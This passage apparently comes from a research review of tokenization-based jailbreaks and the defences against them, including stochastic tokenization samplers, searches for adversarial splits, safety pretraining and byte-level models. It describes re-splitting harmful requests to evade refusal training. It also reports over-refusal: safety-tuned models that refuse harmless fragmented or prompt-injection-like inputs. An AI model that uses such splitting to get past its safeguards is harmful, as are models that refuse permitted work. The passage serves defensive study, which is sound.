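Random splitting weakened the suffix on two of the three models, but it also nearly doubled the success rate of plain requests on Vicuna. The paper concluded that these models are poor at refusing when the usual tokenization is disrupted. Two years later, Geh and colleagues turned that weakness into an attack. Random splitting also made ordinary answers worse. In AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

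The rise on plain requests makes sense. When a server splits an ordinary harmful request at random, it turns an input that safety training covered into one that the training didn't cover, as an attacker would want to do.

Random splitting has some value against an attacker who has chosen a tokenization, because it discards that choice. But it substitutes another unusual split, whereas re-encoding restores the canonical one. Random splitting also gives persistent users a new split on every attempt. If every request had an 11% chance of succeeding on each attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 69% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because 11% is an average and some requests probably fail under nearly any split.

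The same paper suggested moving the random splits into fine-tuning, so that a model would learn to refuse resegmented requests too.

### StochasTok and the splits it misses

The skipping rate in BPE-dropout is an awkward way to control the number of added splits. Steger and colleagues split one English sentence 50,000 times with Llama 3's tokenizer. Raising the rate from 25% to 50% increased the average number of added splits from 3 to 22, and individual draws at the 50% rate had anywhere from 6 to 44.

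Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, proposed a simpler method. It starts from the canonical tokens, picks one at random and replaces it with two vocabulary tokens that spell the same text, if such a pair exists. It then repeats this on the new sequence. The number of attempts is a fixed fraction of the original number of tokens, so at a rate of 0.1 a 200-token text gets 20 attempts. The method works with any tokenizer and uses only tokens already in the vocabulary, so a developer can apply it to an existing model and switch it off later.

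Sims and colleagues wanted models to learn spelling and arithmetic, but one of their results also shows that training on some splits can make a model robust to new ones. They trained small models to add multi-digit numbers. A model trained on single characters was nearly perfect on questions split the same way and nearly always wrong on any other split. The model trained with StochasTok was nearly perfect on its own kind of split and on three other kinds that it hadn't trained on.

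Steger and colleagues found that StochasTok can't produce every possible split of a text and is biased towards some of the splits it can produce.

Suppose a vocabulary contains "revolution", "re", "vol" and "ution", but neither "revol" nor "volution". Then re / vol / ution is a valid tokenization of "revolution". StochasTok splits one token in two at a time, so it would first have to produce either revol / ution or re / volution. Neither is possible with this vocabulary, so a model trained with StochasTok is never trained on re / vol / ution.

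The choice is uneven because StochasTok first picks a token and then picks a way to split it. If one token can be split in only one way and another in five, each token is equally likely to be picked, so the single split comes up half the time and each of the five comes up a tenth of the time.

The team built two samplers to correct this:

- **StochasTok-Uni** decides how many times to cut each canonical token in the same way as StochasTok, then chooses with equal probability among all the ways to make that many cuts. If it decides to cut "revolution" twice, re / vol / ution is as likely as any other three-piece split.
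- **Uniform-K** chooses with equal probability among all tokenizations of the whole text at a given tokenization distance from the canonical one. It can also join letters across a canonical boundary. It could turn p / enguin into peng / uin, which StochasTok and StochasTok-Uni can't do because they only cut inside existing tokens.

### Random splits and chosen splits

Steger and colleagues tested the samplers mainly on Language Game, a set of multiple-choice spelling questions from the StochasTok paper. A typical question is which of four words contains the most b's. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on these questions, then tested it on 500 of them, each in ten random tokenizations.

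After fine-tuning on canonical tokenizations, accuracy was 94.0% on canonically tokenized questions and 29.8 points lower on randomly tokenized ones. The table shows this drop after fine-tuning with each sampler at two rates, measured in splits per canonical token.

| Sampler | Loss at rate 0.1 | Loss at rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| StochasTok | 11.7 points | 0.5 points |
| StochasTok-Uni | 8.8 points | 0.1 points |
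| Uniform-K | 4.8 points | 0.6 points |

Accuracy on canonical questions stayed between 93.6% and 96.2%, so the protection did not reduce it. The uniform samplers did better when splits were rare in training. When splits were more common, all three removed nearly all of the accuracy loss, and the remaining differences are too small to rank them.

The sampler matters more when someone chooses the split. Searching for tokenizations that lead to wrong answers cut the canonically trained model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The accuracy of the model trained with Uniform-K, the best of the samplers, fell to 69.6%.

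That is a large improvement, but the models trained with Uniform-K are still vulnerable to chosen splits. Random splits lowered their scores by at most 4.8 points, while chosen splits lowered them by about 25. A developer who looked only at average results on random splits could conclude that the problem was solved when an attacker could still change the answer to one question in four.

A further experiment examined why models trained with the new samplers resist the search better. The team let StochasTok cut a token directly into three, so that it could reach more tokenizations, though it still didn't sample them uniformly. They also restricted StochasTok-Uni to the tokenizations that the original method could reach, while keeping its sampling uniform. Models trained on a wider range of splits were more resistant when the search ranged more widely or started from a random tokenization. Uniform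 sampling alone made no significant difference. Training should therefore cover as many kinds of split as possible, because a search can find the ones it misses.

A developer could also train on the worst splits instead of random ones, but running a full search for every training example would be expensive. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) uses a shortcut for spelling errors. It considers every version of a sentence with one character changed and picks the version z that maximises

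g · (E(z) − E(x))

E turns a text into the model's input vectors, and the gradient, g, gives the direction of change in those vectors that would increase the model's error fastest. The product estimates how much each change to the text would increase the error, without running the model on every changed text. The same estimate could in principle rank tokenizations, although it would be less accurate for splits far from the original.

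Solved examples in the prompt can provide some protection without training. Steger and colleagues gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters five solved spelling questions before the one it had to answer. Under attack, its accuracy was 18.8% when the examples had canonical tokens and 51.0% when StochasTok-Uni split them. The gain is surprising for so little effort, but an operator who controls the tokens in a prompt could simply re-encode the user's part instead.

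### What the bound says

The same paper gives a mathematical limit on how far resegmentation can move a model's output. For a model with a single layer, it has the form

change in output ≤ C × √k

where k is the largest tokenization distance that the attacker may use, and C depends on the size of the model's weights. Going from a distance of 4 to a distance of 16 therefore doubles the change that the bound allows.

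The bound has no term for how the model was trained, so stochastic training would help only by making the model less sensitive. The evidence that it does so is experimental. Stochastic fine-tuning, unlike canonical fine-tuning, brought the internal vectors for different splits of the same word closer together, especially in later layers.

The bound also doesn't guarantee anything about a real chat model, which has dozens of layers. With large weights, it could be high enough to allow any change at all. The proof treats an attack as replacing k tokens in place, but splitting one token in two shifts every later token by one position, so the two sequences can differ in many more than k places. The bound is best read as an argument that small departures from the canonical tokenization should do less harm than large ones.

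### Teaching refusal on fragmented prompts

All these gains are in question answering. Steger and colleagues recommend stochastic tokenization for fine-tuning in general, but they didn't train or test refusal.

After finding no deliberately fragmented prompts in public safety data, Li and colleagues ran an experiment that tested 68 combinations of conditions, with 55 trained versions of models from five families. It covered both stages of ordinary safety training, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They used direct preference optimisation, a common method, for the second stage.

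Preference training didn't dependably stop the attack. No setting worked with every random seed and every pool of training prompts the team used. The seed fixes chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. This finding covers only the three of five families where the team had ruled out the size of the prompt pool as an explanation.

Supervised fine-tuning on fragmented prompts stopped the attack in three of the five model families, but the models in all three also refused harmless prompts more often. Li and colleagues call this a global collapse and conclude that adding the missing examples isn't enough, at least with their training recipe. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's own weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

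LoRA probably isn't the whole reason for the failure, since Steger and colleagues got their Llama results with an even smaller set of added weights. A more likely reason is that refusal offers a shortcut. In the spelling questions, the split gives no clue to the right answer, so the model has to read the words. But if nearly every fragmented prompt in a safety dataset is harmful, the model can do well in training by refusing anything fragmented. It is uncertain whether this happened in the grid, but other defences have failed in a similar way.

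*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to reject prompt injection. The models rejected most attacks, but they also refused harmless tasks more often when these came at the end of a prompt or when the prompt contained certain trigger words. Their accuracy on science, general-knowledge and mathematics tests fell sharply. They had apparently learned much more about where attacks usually appear and what they look like than about what makes them attacks.

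An earlier paper, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, reported that fine-tuning only on harmful prompts quickly produces a model that refuses everything, so the researchers mixed harmful prompts into mostly harmless training data. When they trained only towards refusals, the success rate of suffix attacks changed by less than one percentage point. When they also trained away from the harmful replies, the model repeated the same word for almost every prompt, even when harmful prompts made up only 5% of the mix.

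A drop in attack success therefore can't show by itself whether training has worked. Li and colleagues propose a paired diagnostic, Conv-Benign, to tell a selective repair from a global collapse. They call it a candidate, so its reliability is still open. The logic is easiest to see with made-up numbers for the share of fragmented prompts that a model refuses:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
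|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 3% |
| After a selective repair | 95% | 4% |
| After a global collapse | 95% | 90% |

The repaired model and the collapsed one look the same on harmful prompts, so telling them apart requires harmless prompts that are also fragmented. A standard test for excessive refusal would miss the fault, because a model that had learned to refuse fragmented text would still answer ordinary harmless prompts.

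The obvious next experiment would combine the two approaches. Developers would tokenize equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests at random, then train the model to refuse the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones, so that the split carries no information about harm. They would test the model on random tokenizations and on the worst ones a search could find. No such experiment seems to have been published, although the suggestion to fine-tune refusal on random splits dates from 2023.

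*Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* comes closest to this approach, since it trained a model to give respelled prompts the same outputs as their English versions. An advantage of matching outputs is that the training can use harmless prompts in the same way as harmful ones.

### Building safety into pretraining

Geh and colleagues argue that the fix may have to come earlier, in pretraining, which might make refusal generalize across tokenizations, as it does with meaning. They didn't test this.

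Others have put safety into pretraining for different reasons. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) filtered the data, rewrote harmful web pages to add context, turned harmful prompts into dialogues that end in refusals, and tagged unsafe passages. Attack success rates fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses a similar mix and inserts an unsafe-content tag at about 5% of token positions in harmful examples. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that clean data can't be enough, because a model can combine harmless knowledge into harmful behaviour. Its method regularly inserts short judgements about whether the preceding text is safe.

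This work makes it plausible that early safety training goes deeper, but evidence on unusual tokenizations is lacking. The safety examples would normally pass through the standard tokenizer like other pretraining text, so the model would still see refusals only after canonically tokenized requests. Early training would help with other splits only if it were extensive enough for refusal to generalise to them. Zheng and colleagues' small fine-tuning experiment gives reason to doubt that lack of scale is the obstacle.

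A developer could also vary the splits during pretraining. Steger and colleagues did this with a 50-million-parameter model, tiny by current standards. They then fine-tuned it on CUTE, a set of spelling tasks such as deleting a letter from a word. The table gives the model's accuracy with canonical tokens and with tokenizations chosen by the search. "Varied" means StochasTok at a rate of 0.5 in pretraining and Uniform-K at a rate of 1 in fine-tuning.

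| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Canonical | Chosen splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Canonical | 62% | 7% |
| Varied | Canonical | 79% | 21% |
| Canonical | Varied | 74% | 43% |
| Varied | Varied | 86% | 71% |

Pretraining on varied splits followed by ordinary fine-tuning left the model easy to attack. If refusal responds to training as spelling does, safety work in pretraining won't remove the need for varied splits in fine-tuning, though the two together work much better than either alone. Spelling tasks probably overstate the method's benefit, since splitting words shows a model their letters, and accuracy on canonical tokens also rose.

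Varied pretraining also made the model considerably worse at predicting canonical text, raising its perplexity from 29.8 to 53.1. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, the set of school science questions, fell from 37.8% to 33.0%. This is partly because the model had to learn to produce unusual splits as well as read them. In fine-tuning, a developer can avoid this by using unusual splits only in the request and keeping the reply canonical. Provilkov and colleagues similarly found that, for translation with large datasets, varying the splits only in the source language worked best.

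The benefit of varied pretraining for altered text is doubtful. On the TokSuite tests, with canonical tokens, the model's overall accuracy fell slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%. Accuracy on text with keyboard errors rose from 29.3% to 41.5%, but those percentages match 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41, a gain of five questions.

### Models that read bytes

A more radical proposal is to abandon subword tokens. A byte-level model has only one input sequence for any given text, because the standard encoding gives each character a fixed series of bytes. An attacker therefore cannot choose a different tokenization of the same text.

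Boundary manipulation is still possible in a byte-level model but should do less damage. Putting an h in front of "idea" adds one byte and leaves the other four unchanged, whereas in a subword model it can replace every token in the word. Altıntaş and colleagues found a milder version of this difference among ordinary tokenizers. Typing errors tended to do more harm with tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens than with those that use smaller pieces.

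In Tao and colleagues' tests, the character-based CANINE lost its lead over three subword models when the noise affected whole words instead of characters. All four models then kept between 85% and 90% of their score. CANINE's advantage was therefore specific to changes inside words, as one would expect if broken tokens cause the damage.

*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) tests whether a subword model can catch up with byte-level models given enough training. It converted a Llama model with 3 billion parameters into byte-level versions, then fine-tuned the original and the converted versions on noisy text from HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most natural continuation of a text. When the text had spaces between all its characters, the subword model's score stayed at 46.6 even after ten passes through the training data, while a byte-level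 version's rose from 48.8 to 56.1. Across all kinds of noise, though, the best byte-level version scored only about one point higher than the subword model. Training on noisy text seems to help a subword model handle most alterations, but not the most extreme fragmentation.

Splitting text into bytes makes sequences much longer. The 613-character speech that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits into 128 tokens would be at least 613 bytes, so a simple byte-level model would process nearly five times as many positions. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) reduces the computation by training mostly on compressed text and letting the finished model read raw bytes. In its tests on programming problems, a plain byte-level model with 7 billion parameters solved 26.2% of the unaltered problems, fewer than the subword model, but its score fell much less when the wording or layout changed. This difference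 was largest for changes to spacing and indentation. When the changes affected the code's syntax, every model did much worse.

These experiments measure general accuracy, and published tests of refusal in byte-level models are hard to find. A byte-level model would still learn refusal from requests that mostly use ordinary spelling. Because "fone" and "phone" are different byte sequences, the model would have to learn to refuse a respelled request as it would the original.
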